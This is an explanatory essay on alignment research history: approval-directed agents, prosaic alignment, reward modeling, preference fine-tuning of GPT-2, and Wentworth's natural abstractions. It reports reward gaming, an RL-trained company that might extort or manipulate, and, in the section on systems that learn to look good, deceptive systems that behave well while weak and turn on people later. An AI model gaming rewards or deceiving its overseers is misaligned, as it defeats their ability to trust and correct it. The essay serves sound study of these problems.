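Tom's shopping assistant can produce a sensible opinion about cigarettes, but nothing connects the opinion to what it orders. In 2014, Christiano had described one way to connect them in an essay now on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of mathematics and AI safety, as *Approval directed agents*. In it, a person called Hugh oversees a machine called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

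An assistant of this kind would predict how Tom would rate "order cigarettes" and "leave them out" if he had an afternoon to think about it, then take the action with the higher predicted rating. It would not need to settle whether Tom really wants to smoke.

### Rating actions instead of outcomes

Christiano wanted an alternative to machines that pursue goals. Someone who gives a powerful machine a goal has to evaluate outcomes, which could mean judging the entire future of the universe. To judge one action, a person needs to know what the machine knows about the situation, but doesn't need a finished theory of what is good.

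This limits Arthur to actions that look good to both of them. If Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may lose the game. To address this, Christiano proposed that Arthur predict what Hugh would say if he had many hours, several assistants and a powerful computer, without the real Hugh having to do that work. Arthur could also help Hugh supervise a more capable successor.

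Mistakes do less damage under this approach. If Hugh is apathetic and would rate actions carelessly, Arthur will work carelessly, and Hugh will probably notice. By contrast, a machine with a slightly wrong goal, like Hibbard's maximiser of smiles, could better achieve that goal by hiding the error. In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano argued that a machine needs "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to avoid some errors, such as killing. The exact boundaries of a concept, which worried Yudkowsky, therefore matter less when the machine only has to avoid obviously terrible actions.

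Hugh still has to choose his ratings carefully. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. Suppose Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the others. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh can prevent this by penalising needless caution only slightly. If turning back from a sound bridge earned 0.995, the expected rating for turning back would be 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.995, and Arthur would turn back.

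### What Arthur needs to know already

How Arthur predicts the ratings depends on what other AI research makes available. If a system could answer questions in ordinary English, the job would be easy. For each action, programmers would ask it what number from 0 to 1 Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. At the other extreme, if a system could handle only exact mathematical statements, programmers would have to define Hugh's approval as an algorithm.

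According to Christiano, people share all their concepts with the machine when they use English, and only the most primitive ones when they use mathematics. He expected something in between, where "we will share some but not all of our concepts".

He was less comfortable with a machine that could learn only from examples, meaning actions that Hugh had already rated. One of his three biggest concerns was whether examples could define approval or whether such machines "already need a shared vocabulary with their programmers", though he was cautiously optimistic. He also noted that there is much more data about what leads to what than about what a user approves of, but he thought the usual techniques could deal with that.

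Pre-training on text later supplied much of this vocabulary, which is why a modest number of ratings can have such a large effect. But Christiano treated shared concepts as something that progress in AI might or might not provide, and he did not say where they would come from.

His proposal still closely matches fine-tuning on ratings, in which contractors judge the response itself, as Hugh judges the action. But Hugh's rating is the one he would give after long thought, while contractors rate responses in the time available. Arthur also uses a prediction of Hugh's rating before each action. A fine-tuned model uses no such prediction, because training has already changed its parameters and the reward model is no longer involved.

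Christiano foresaw a problem with relying on training in this way. He wrote that the agent that got the most approval in tests would not necessarily keep seeking approval, "any more than humans are reliable reproductive-fitness-maximizers". Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people invented contraception to avoid having children.

About a year after the original essay, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he condensed the idea into one instruction: choose the action *a* that maximises V(a), the extent to which the operator would consider *a* a good action "upon reflection". He noted that formally defining V would require formal definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection". Researchers still use the idea without those definitions. AI safety researcher David Lindner discussed a recent version on Filan's podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025). At each step, the system gets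 a reward for results, which is often zero until the task is finished, plus a reward for how much sense people think the action makes in the long term. It learns to maximise the sum for that step.

### Advanced AI without new ideas

On 19 November 2016 Christiano argued for working on what he called prosaic AI alignment. He used "prosaic" AGI to mean a system that can replicate human behaviour and is built without qualitatively new ideas about "how intelligence works". He thought there was a more than 10% chance that people would build it. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and for 30 years learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that require understanding how to think. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years.

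He thought developers would most likely use reinforcement learning to train such a system once it had to surpass people, because extending other methods that far would take new ideas. Researchers could already write a program that might, with enough computing power, become superhuman at a game with a score, but they had nothing similar for human values.

Christiano wrote that we had "no way to use RL [reinforcement learning] to actually interpret and implement human wishes", and could only have an AI pursue a reward that a computer can easily calculate. His example was an automated company trained with RL to maximise profit. It might make cheaper widgets, but it might also influence governments and extort or manipulate its competitors. Its owners and the law can control it while it is weak. If it becomes too powerful for them to control, nobody has a method for making it represent even its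 shareholders' interests.

Christiano used this to argue for starting alignment work immediately. Building prosaic AGI would, by definition, reveal nothing fundamentally new about intelligence, so he expected the alignment problem to look much the same when prosaic AGI arrived as it did in 2016. He thought existing alignment proposals depended only weakly on technical details such as network design or extra training objectives, though those details might become critical later.

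Christiano's forecast about methods has held up well. Developers made language models mostly by giving known learning algorithms far more data and computing power. They adopted a new network design, the transformer, in 2017, but he had counted network designs among the details.

He did not foresee that a machine might learn human concepts through pre-training, before receiving any reward. In his account, a system gets its abilities from reinforcement learning, and people then have to find a way to put their wishes into the reward. Pre-training on text made that second task easier, because a network that can read English and has learned what people object to can help calculate how well an answer suits someone. The reward therefore no longer has to be as crude as profit. Text prediction was the kind of technical detail he expected to matter little at that stage.

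The gap Christiano described has narrowed but hasn't closed. A reward model predicts what people will approve of, and people can approve of things that go against their wishes. A reader later suggested to Christiano that wisely chosen rewards should produce a mind that carries out human wishes. He replied that he didn't think anyone knew how to choose such rewards. He agreed that reinforcement learning need not produce a system that tries to get reward. It produces one that gets a lot of reward in situations like those in training, and what that system would do in other situations remains an open question.

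Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano answered that it is very hard to be sure a problem has no solution, because the claim covers every solution anyone might think of. He also thought strong evidence of infeasibility would be valuable, because people would then know they had to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he again expected AI that resembles current systems to be easier to align than MIRI believed.

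By May 2020, enough people were working on the problem for Hubinger, a MIRI researcher, to write a survey of it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares approaches that all assume current machine-learning methods. Christiano joined OpenAI after finishing his doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran its team responsible for aligning language models (Filan, 2021), helping to build what he had earlier said was missing.

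### The assumption that intentions are learnable

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed much the same remedy in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They divided the problem in two. A reward model learns from a user's feedback what to achieve, and an agent learns by reinforcement learning how to achieve it. Users do not have to demonstrate the task. For example, asking for coffee every morning at 8 is much easier than making it at 8 for several days so that a robot can learn the routine.

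The plan depends on an explicit assumption: "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." They gave several reasons for it. Most people manage to learn what others intend, so it can't be extraordinarily difficult. Learning intentions requires many fuzzy concepts, but machine learning handles those well given enough labelled data. For example, networks had learned to tell cats from dogs, although nobody can write down exactly how they differ visually. Some intentions may also have no simple definition, in which case learning them is the only option.

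The comparison with people is the weakest of these reasons, because people share genes and upbringing with the people they are trying to understand, as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had pointed out in 2012. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that agents without human inductive biases might solve tasks in surprising ways. As evidence they cited adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer. They also acknowledged that networks perform poorly on data unlike their training data, but called these problems "relevant but not contradictory" to the assumption. They did not claim that the plan would work, and they left aside whose intentions an agent should follow.

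In discussing how much feedback the method would need, they considered the more hopeful possibility that an agent effective at a broad range of real-world tasks would have had to learn concepts closely related to what its users want. These include cooperation, fairness and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and want). If the agent already has a concept of fairness, feedback only has to indicate that concept, which might take far less effort than teaching it from scratch.

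This is close to the claim about unplanned moral concepts, though Leike and colleagues offered it as a possibility and were thinking of an agent that learns by doing tasks. They also briefly discussed learning from existing data, including text. They wrote that films and prose contain "a lot of useful information about human intentions" and cited Riedl and Harrison's work on stories. Most of this material has no labels, so researchers could either pre-train a network on it as it is or pay people to annotate it.

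They estimated that annotating every film longer than 40 minutes in the Internet Movie Database would cost about $50 million, assuming about 500,000 hours of film, ten hours of work per hour of film, and pay of $10 an hour. They said little about pre-training, which developers of language models went on to use.

Leike and colleagues thought the greatest weakness of their approach might be reward gaming, in which an agent finds behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly. In an experiment with Atari games, researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. The reward model's estimate of the agent's performance rose while its actual score in the game plummeted. Leike and colleagues suggested that people should keep giving feedback while the agent trains, to correct the reward model's errors as the agent discovers them.

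### Predicting approval from a library

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his ideas on nanotechnology, suggested getting the judgements from existing writing. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that advanced AI would come as a range of services that perform particular tasks, and that it need not be a single agent with its own goals. Some of these services would need to know what people find acceptable.

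Drexler credited Russell with observing that writing is a rich source of human opinions about actions and their effects. He added that "intelligent systems could apply this information in developing predictive models of human approval", as well as of disapproval and disagreement. The models would learn from text and video, including news, history, fiction, advice columns, law and philosophy, that record millions of person-years of real and imagined events and people's responses to them. Developers could add the results of challenges in which members of the public look for cases at the limits of the models' understanding.

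Russell wanted a machine to read literature and infer the preferences behind people's behaviour, which runs into the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Drexler's model only has to predict how people would judge an action, and the text already contains their judgements. His list also suggests an answer to Christiano's worry that data about approval is scarce. An advice column consists almost entirely of such data, for example when a reader describes breaking a promise to a friend and the columnist says whether it was wrong.

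Drexler imagined using these models inside other services. If a town asked an AI system to design a bridge, the approval model would help the system include standard features that people like, such as a footpath, even if nobody asked for them. It would also rule out designs whose side effects people would predictably hate, and help the system ask the town useful questions. Drexler pointed out that a model that predicts approval is not an agent. He also thought developers could protect it from distortion by keeping its development separate from its use.

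But predicting approval is different from seeking it, and Drexler discussed the danger of seeking it in connection with advice. Training a system to give advice that gets results also trains it to make people accept the advice, since rejected advice achieves nothing. Drexler's solution was to judge advice by what would happen if the client followed it. The system then gains nothing by manipulating clients, because the judgement doesn't depend on how likely they are to follow the advice. He warned that competition between developers could undermine this, because the most popular system may be the one whose advice is the most appealing, just as false news stories can attract the most attention. Companies that fine-tune assistants on their users' ratings also have an incentive to make advice appealing.

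Of the forecasts in this section, Drexler's relies most on existing text to teach a machine what people approve of. He described a model that developers would build for that purpose, and he expected machine learning to make such models possible before advanced AI agents existed.

### How comparisons become a reward

In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, tried these ideas on a language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In an early version, the team asked people to score pieces of text from 1 to 10, but two good judges would often use the scale differently, and scores drifted as the model's writing changed. So the team instead showed people four continuations of the same text and asked them to pick the best.

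The reward model has to turn these choices into numbers. It reads a prompt x and a response y and gives a reward r(x, y). The rewards for a set of responses then imply a probability that a person will choose a particular one, y_b:

P(y_b) = e^(r(x, y_b)) / Σ e^(r(x, y_i))

The sum is over all the responses offered. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the choices people made, or equivalently, to reduce the average of −ln P.

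Suppose Ana asks whether her daughter's illness was a good enough reason to break her promise. Response A is that the illness was a good enough reason, and that she should apologise to her friend. Response B is that a promise is a promise. At first the reward model gives A a reward of 0.5 and B a reward of 1.0, so it predicts that a person will choose A with probability e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^1.0), or about 0.38. The person chooses A, so the model's penalty is −ln 0.38, or 0.97. Training then raises A's reward and lowers B's. If they become 1.2 and 0.3, the probability of choosing A rises to 0.71 and the penalty falls to 0.34. Both depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to each reward would not change them.

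With two responses, this is the noisy rationality rule with b equal to 1. The rule is more reasonable for someone carefully comparing two answers than for a smoker being offered a cigarette by a colleague, but any consistent mistake by the judges still becomes part of the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues started the reward model as a copy of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a new final layer that produces a single number. The model therefore did not have to learn English from the comparisons.

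They then trained another copy of the model by reinforcement learning to write text that the reward model scored highly. They adjusted the reward to stop this copy from straying too far from the original:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here ρ is the probability that the original language model would write y, π is the probability that the fine-tuned one would, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If fine-tuning has made a sentence 100 times more likely and β is 0.1, the penalty lowers the reward for that sentence by 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46. Ziegler and colleagues explained that people judged only the style, while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. When they removed the penalty, the model produced strings of repeated words and fragments such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

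Ziegler and colleagues wrote that Natasha Jaques and colleagues had already trained dialogue systems on people's implicit preferences, and that Florian Böhm and colleagues were independently learning a reward for summaries from human evaluations. Ziegler and colleagues' work was the first at OpenAI to fine-tune a pre-trained language model on human preferences.

### Cheerful stories and copied summaries

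The first two tasks were about style. The model continued a passage from a novel, and people chose the most positive and happy continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. After 5,000 comparisons, judges preferred the fine-tuned model to the original for cheerfulness on 88% of passages and for description on 86%. Using 20,000 comparisons gave about the same results.

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model without new human judgements, with a reward from a classifier that had learned to recognise favourable Amazon reviews. Judges preferred the model trained on their own choices in 77% of cases. Favourable reviews are related to happy scenes in novels, but people could tell the difference between them.

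They suspected that so few comparisons were enough because language models can learn to classify sentiment from very few examples, citing Radford and colleagues' work on Amazon reviews. If they were right, the network could already distinguish cheerful text from gloomy text, and it learned from the comparisons which of the two to write.

The team then tried summarizing news articles and Reddit posts, using up to 60,000 comparisons. Judges preferred the model's summaries to ones that people had written for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But the model's summaries copied whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% of the time for news. Judges slightly preferred an even simpler method, taking the first three sentences of the text.

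Copying helps keep summaries accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of the fine-tuned model's summaries of each type and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only claims that the original supported. For the model without fine-tuning, the figure was 6 out of 30 on both. They had told the judges to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, so a model that copied would do well. This doesn't explain why the judges ranked copied sentences above good summaries by people. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that some judges worked quickly by checking whether the sentences appeared in the article. They called this a mismatch between the quality they wanted the model to learn and what the judges evaluated.

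The ratings were also noisy. When two judges chose the best of the same four texts, they agreed 38% of the time on cheerfulness and 46% on Reddit summaries, compared with 25% by chance. Two members of the research team agreed with each other only a little over 60% of the time.

In one training run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have made the model produce gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent while training pushed the model toward the lowest ratings. Because judges had been instructed to reject sexually explicit text, the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only when training had finished.

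This was the sign problem that Armstrong and Mindermann had described, except that the error was in the code and not in an inference about a person. The reward model had learned well enough what its judges found offensive, and the same knowledge was used to produce offensive output.

### Was the concept already there?

Forecasters who agreed that human judgement should guide machine learning disagreed about how much that judgement would have to teach. Leike and colleagues mainly expected it to supply the concepts, since their case for learning intentions relied on having enough labelled data, though they thought a capable agent might already have some of these concepts. Christiano expected in 2014 that people and machines would have some concepts in common, and hoped that examples could define approval even without a shared vocabulary. Drexler expected machines to learn the human concept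 from existing written works, and public challenges to refine it.

Ziegler and colleagues' results on style suggest that the network had learned the concept of cheerfulness before people rated its text. If people's choices had taught it the concept, 20,000 of them should have taught it more than 5,000 did. Cheerfulness is an easy case, though, because Radford and colleagues had already shown that a network can learn to track sentiment by predicting text. Ziegler and colleagues did not test concepts such as promise-keeping or fairness.

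The summaries show that the judges' behaviour matters even if a network has a suitable concept. GPT-2 may well have had the beginnings of a concept of an accurate summary and some way of recognising copied text. A judge who checks whether a sentence is true and a judge who checks whether it appears in the article will both reject an invented claim and accept a copied one. The ratings could separate the two concepts only if someone rewarded a sentence that was true but not copied, and the fast judges had no reason to do so.

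## Natural abstractions and alignment by default

The network that Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned seems to have had a concept of cheerfulness before anyone rated its stories. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on the mathematics of abstraction, considered whether the same could be true of human values as a whole in *Alignment By Default*. He published the post on 12 August 2020, less than three months after the GPT-3 paper. He assumed that developers would continue adding data and computing power and keeping whatever worked, and he gave about a 10% chance that this alone would produce an AI that pursues human values.

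His argument has four steps:

1. Any model that predicts the world well enough contains human values somewhere, because it has to predict people.
2. That is not enough to make the values usable. Someone, or some later stage of training, also has to locate them inside the model.
3. Networks trained to predict often keep concepts such as "tree" in a place that is simple to describe. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a broad class of them would do the same with human values.
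4. Later training on rough human feedback may then make a system rely on the concept it already has, because that is the easiest way to score well. He gave this a 10–20% chance, assuming that the concept is simple to locate.

Multiplying the last two steps gives a range of 7% (0.7 × 0.1) to 14% (0.7 × 0.2), which is consistent with his overall figure of about 10%. For the long run, in which AI systems design their successors, he gave "maybe half that", or about 5%. He still thought this path might be more likely to work than several elaborate proposals, including versions of inverse reinforcement learning.

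### Values inside a predictor

A simulation of every molecule in Tom's body could be accurate enough to predict each cigarette he will accept. It would contain all the information about Tom's values, just as Tom himself does. But his shopping assistant couldn't use it to decide what to buy, because nothing in the simulation marks which patterns of molecule positions are his values. Wentworth wrote that the hard part is "pointing to the thing", not learning it. Christiano's easy goal inference problem has the same difficulty, but starts from a table of Tom's behaviour instead of a simulation of his molecules.

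Hibbard argued in 2012 that a machine that models the world accurately also models human values. The first step of Wentworth's argument makes the same claim, but only about models that predict people. One reader pointed out that a model could be good enough at nuclear physics to design fusion reactors and contain nothing about human values, and Wentworth agreed. Whether a model learns human values therefore depends heavily on its training data. A network trained on novels and letters has to predict people in almost every sentence.

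### Why "tree" is easy to find

The problem of location also arises with trees. A model of every molecule in a forest contains the trees but does not mark where one ends and the next begins. Yet researchers had found that some image networks represent "tree" with a single neuron or a simple combination of a few. This happened across different network designs and datasets, so Wentworth looked for the explanation in the properties of trees themselves.

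Wentworth proposed that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of something that keeps the information relevant far away and discards the rest. The exact position of each molecule in a trunk has no predictable effect on someone across the field, because the random motion of the air swamps it. The summary should stay much the same whichever faraway things one considers. A network with limited capacity cannot track every molecule, so it does best to keep the summary, and a different network in the same world should keep roughly the same one. Sotala and Cannell had already argued that good learners would arrive at similar concepts, and Wentworth added an account of which concepts those would be.

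His clearest example is a gas in a box, which he describes in *The Plan* (2025), a yearly account of his research. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds, so after a short time only the total energy, volume and number of molecules help predict the gas. This is true for a person, an alien or a superintelligence, because the limit comes from the physics of the gas.

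Wentworth called the general result the Telephone Theorem. In a world where things directly affect only their neighbours, information can matter at a great distance only if each step along the way preserves it almost perfectly, as in the children's game of telephone, where a word that one child mishears never reaches the end of the line. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Daniel Filan asked him about a house that beams a television programme in one direction and its residents' heart rates in another. Wentworth agreed that different abstractions could then hold in different directions. The same difficulty arises with people, because the facts about a person that matter to their doctor are not the ones that matter to a tobacco company.

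Readers of the 2020 post questioned its tree example. One thought concepts come from both the world and the learner's inductive bias. Neither brains nor image networks have a concept that covers heads and thumbs but no other body part, perhaps because both are biased toward patterns whose parts lie close together. If concepts depend partly on bias, different learners will share them only as far as they share biases, as Yudkowsky argued in 2008.

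Donald Hobson suspected that the neuron in Wentworth's illustration responded to green things rather than trees. Wentworth replied that the network had been trained against a second network, itself trained to detect the first one's fake pictures, which would have made use of such a crude error. Hobson answered that a concept of trees must be somewhere in the network, but the neuron the researchers had picked might not be it. Wentworth accepted that this was plausible. This matters because his 70% estimate depends on the concept being simple to locate as well as present.

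Hobson also predicted that two networks trained on different data would often disagree about borderline cases, such as plastic Christmas trees. Wentworth did not think this would make the category vague, because a cluster of points on a graph can have an exact centre and spread even if it is unclear whether some outlying point belongs to it. Hobson agreed that this is true of clusters shaped like bell curves, but not of every shape. For example, points scattered evenly over an L made of three squares could have come from a tall rectangle with a square beside it or from a wide rectangle with a square on top, and no number of points would be enough to tell which.

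### Are human values one thing?

Wentworth thought that "human" was a natural abstraction, as "tree" is, and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. Someone who knows what one person values knows something about strangers, just as knowing how oaks branch is useful for predicting the shape of distant oaks. He expected readers to object that human values are a jumble of habits left over from evolution, and answered that a tree is also a jumble produced by evolution, yet "tree" is still a natural abstraction.

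A reader called dxu thought this was the point on which Yudkowsky's side and almost everyone else disagreed. Wentworth later identified the same disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He wrote that if natural abstraction fails, a faithful translation of human concepts into an AI's internal language would be very long, so giving the AI those concepts would take extreme precision. If it basically works, the translation is short, and many technical approaches to alignment become possible again.

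Another reader, avturchin, said he believed in eating less but also wanted to overeat, and alternated between binges and fasting. A system that predicted him well could conclude that he valued both eating less and overeating. He regarded only the belief in eating less as his real values, and thought someone always has to assume which part of a person counts as their real values. Tom's cigarettes raise the same problem. Wentworth replied that the system would be predicting the whole world, including the results of medical and psychological experiments, so it would have to model what goes on inside people.

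That answers part of the objection. Experiments might show that one brain process produces the binges and another the resolution to fast, but deciding which of the two an AI should serve would still require one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

Avturchin also thought "human values" was a term from twentieth-century psychology, and that an AI might divide the mind in another way that predicts better. Wentworth answered that people had recognised each other's wants long before the twentieth century. His rough test for a natural abstraction was whether people can usually tell what someone means from a few examples, without a definition. He thought human values clearly passed and evolutionary fitness probably did not.

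The test is weaker than it looks, since people may agree about the examples only because they are all human. People can also share an idea of something that does not exist. A reader called Vaniver gave the example of a voting system that meets a short list of reasonable requirements, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved no system can meet all at once. Many people would say they understood such a system.

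### What the 70% referred to

Wentworth later said that nearly everyone he had talked to about the post had missed the distinction between human values and their inputs, the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, as opposed to quantum fields. He was confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, but much less confident about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the category "tree" does. In another comment, he explained that his 70% estimate had been for the natural abstraction hypothesis together with this claim about inputs, and that his estimate was by then 85% or more.

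The 2020 wording does not support this reading. The post applies the 70% to networks that "end up with a simple embedding of human values", where an embedding is a concept's place in the model, and the summary repeats this. The comparison with branching patterns is also about values, and the post never singles out their inputs. His replies to readers were mixed. He told one reader that he was much less sure about values than about their inputs, but told dxu that people's concept of human values is a natural abstraction of the values people have.

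The difference matters because, in the fourth step, the system does well by using a model of human values that it already has. A network that has good concepts of promises, daughters and party invitations, but no concept of what people want in relation to them, has no such model for feedback to pick out. So the 85% cannot simply replace the 70% in the multiplication.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the post, described a benefit that still holds after the clarification. Values are simpler to express in concepts like these than in raw data, so a network that has the concepts needs fewer labelled examples to learn what people value. If people rate Ana's two excuses, a network that can already recognise a promise and a sick child only has to learn how they bear on each other. But Kosoy warned that pre-training cannot reduce the number of examples to zero, and that researchers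 still need some account of how the examples relate to values. Her claim can also be tested by measuring how many examples a pre-trained network needs.

### Feedback that is neither too bad nor too good

Any record of what people want, such as their ratings, is an imperfect proxy. Ratings also reflect the rater's haste, mood and preference for a confident tone. A system that learns to satisfy the ratings perfectly will therefore exploit those flaws, which is why people usually hope for better data. Wentworth argued that noisy data could help. If the ratings are noisy enough, a system may be unable to distinguish what people value from what these raters reward. If it already has a concept of what people value, using that concept is easier than building a model of the raters.

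He wrote that this requires "hitting a window", in which the feedback is good enough to indicate human values but too rough to reveal how people produced it.

To illustrate the window with invented numbers, suppose raters compare pairs of answers and choose the better one 70% of the time, except in one pair out of 20, where the worse answer sounds more confident and they choose it 70% of the time. A network could fit these ratings with a simple rule, that raters prefer better answers, or with an exact rule that includes the exception. Suppose it takes 100 bits to point to the network's existing concept of a better answer and another 200 bits to describe the exception.

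The simple rule predicts the ratings better than guessing by about 0.094 bits per pair, so it makes up for its 100 bits after about 1,100 pairs. The exact rule gains only another 0.024 bits per pair and makes up for its 200 bits after about 8,200 pairs. The network therefore does best by using its concept of a better answer when it has between about 1,100 and 8,200 pairs, and by modelling the raters when it has more.

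If the raters follow the same pattern only 55% of the time, the window runs from about 17,000 pairs to about 138,000. Noise delays the network in learning the raters' weakness, but it also delays learning about good answers by about the same factor. If the concept of a better answer took fewer bits to locate, the network would start using it sooner and the window would widen. Real training does not follow bit counts this neatly, but the example shows why the fourth step depends so heavily on the third.

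Wentworth said the window might not exist. He thought most training objectives are so poor that a little data exposes the difference between the objective and what people value. The copied summaries in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment fit his description.

Chris Leong pointed out a more specific rival to human values, the concept of what people say about values. A system that predicts people very well will have this concept too, and probably several versions of it, one for each group that talks about values differently. Ratings are things people say, so they will match one of these concepts better than they match the values themselves. Wentworth basically agreed, and said this was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis was right. He confirmed that his 10–20% figure came from this problem.

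Leong's objection applies especially to language models, because their training data consists of what people say. A person asked for a favourite food might say "kale salad". In the 2022 interview, Wentworth was extremely skeptical of such answers, which he thought people choose for how they sound to others. A system that learned to predict these answers correctly might still be wrong about what people like to eat. The difference between what people say and what they value may be smaller for moral questions, because people decide what counts as a good excuse partly by talking about it, but people also profess principles they do not hold.

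### Systems that learn to look good

Developers could look for the window by trial and error, keeping the systems that seem to do what people want. Wentworth thought the most likely failure was what he called deception, which could arise from this process without any system intending to deceive anyone. The process selects for seeming to do what people want, and his scenario includes no way to tell which systems actually do it.

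Other readers were more worried about a system that acquires a goal of its own during training, behaves well while it is weak, and turns on people once it is strong. Wentworth thought natural abstractions made this less likely, because if many learners arrive at the same correct concept of what training rewards, a system is less likely to pursue a distorted version of it.

Evan Hubinger replied that this rules out only one kind of failure. A system could learn exactly the right concept, still pursue something else, and use the concept to work out what its trainers want to see. He thought natural abstractions made such deception more likely, because they give the system accurate knowledge of its trainers' aims before it has settled on its own. Wentworth mostly agreed, but he counted deception as a problem with the feedback, since any system trained to win approval can learn to mislead even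 if it has no separate goal. Either way, the system would know what people value and not act on it, as Muehlhauser had warned Hibbard in 2012.

As Christiano had noted, evolution looks like a precedent for this failure, since people do not reliably pursue reproductive fitness. Wentworth argued that fitness is a harder concept for evolution to build into an organism because it depends on the organism's surroundings, whereas all the information about a person's values is inside the person. He added that he did not feel he fully understood the difference.

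Wentworth's long-run estimate is lower because an AI aligned in this way would have to help align the next one. If everything had worked, the AI would have a basically correct model of human values and would build a successor with a more precise one. If it had only learned to look good, it would build a successor that was better at looking good. Wentworth thought the first kind of AI would be the best outcome available, but he knew of no sure way to tell the two apart.

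Wei Dai asked whether such an AI would also need to reason about philosophy, because people are confused about their own values. If text prediction could teach that, he argued, later versions of GPT should be able to solve open philosophical problems. Wentworth thought an AI might find the right way to represent values without philosophical reasoning, much as a learner can form a concept without analysing it. Dai doubted that this would be enough to avoid disaster, and Wentworth mostly agreed.

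### What the theorems prove

In 2020 the natural abstraction hypothesis was an informal idea with some suggestive examples. By the 2022 interview Wentworth had divided it into three claims: that many kinds of minds will arrive at similar abstractions, that people mostly use those abstractions, and that the abstractions come from information that matters at a distance. He had theorems about the last claim, but they did not yet cover which minds would converge.

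Wentworth thought babies were evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. A baby can learn what "apple" means from one or two examples, although an astronomical number of concepts would fit those examples by the kind of count Yudkowsky used. Wentworth concluded that babies must already have a short list of candidate concepts, and natural abstractions could explain where the list comes from.

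Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a result about translation between minds. Two learners agree on the probability of everything they might see in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain it with different hidden quantities. A hidden quantity Λ, such as the temperature of a gas, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

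Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0

Mediation means that someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by seeing the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ, since H measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. Temperature meets both conditions for two well-separated portions of a gas. A thermometer gives the same reading in either portion, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the molecules in one portion by observing those in the other.

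If the first learner's quantity is a natural latent and the second learner's quantity meets at least the mediation condition, the theorem guarantees that the second quantity determines the first. Everything the two parts have in common passes through the second learner's quantity, and a natural latent is something they have in common, because either part reveals it. Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that only a quantity that can be worked out from each part alone is sure to be determined by the second learner's quantity. This is because the second learner might use X₁ or X₂ itself as its hidden quantity.

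The result still holds when the conditions are only approximately true. For example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does it again. Knowing the flips in one batch leaves an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits about the majority in the other. The theorem guarantees that a learner who thinks only about the coin's bias can work out Carol's majority with at most twice that uncertainty, or about 0.12 bits.

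Tom's smoking is also like a biased coin. Under the noisy rationality rule, any long stretch of his choices reveals the product br, and once br is known, one stretch gives no further information about another. So br is approximately a natural latent, and two learners who predict Tom equally well must agree on it. They can still disagree about the sign of r, and therefore about whether he likes cigarettes.

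Natural latents do not always exist, and the theorem assumes that both learners make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts. Wentworth and Lorell did not prove that different minds will use natural latents. They argue that learners with limited capacity should tend to use them, and point to evidence that separately trained networks develop similar internal representations.

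### The theory in 2025 and 2026

Wentworth now treats natural latents as a first foothold. He wrote in *The Plan* that his main focus had shifted to finding the next one, which he called "wide open, very exploratory". The mathematics describes which information has to pass from one part of the world to another, but gives much less detail on how to represent it. It is also unclear what laws connect high-level quantities once they are found. He thought it was even less settled how a trained network comes to represent the structure of the world.

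The 70% forecast was about that last question, whether human values would have a simple location in a network, but five years of theory have mostly dealt with which summaries of the world are natural. A proof that a concept is natural would still not show that it is stored in an accessible place in a network. Researchers can look for such a place directly in language models, even without the theory.

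In *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner formally proved several of Wentworth's results, including the Telephone Theorem, and criticised the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. They were unsure whether it was much closer to a major experimental test than it had been two years earlier. Wentworth replied that he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, and that the details he was still working out were hard to measure. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers, and lists related theories, including Sam Eisenstat's work on condensation.

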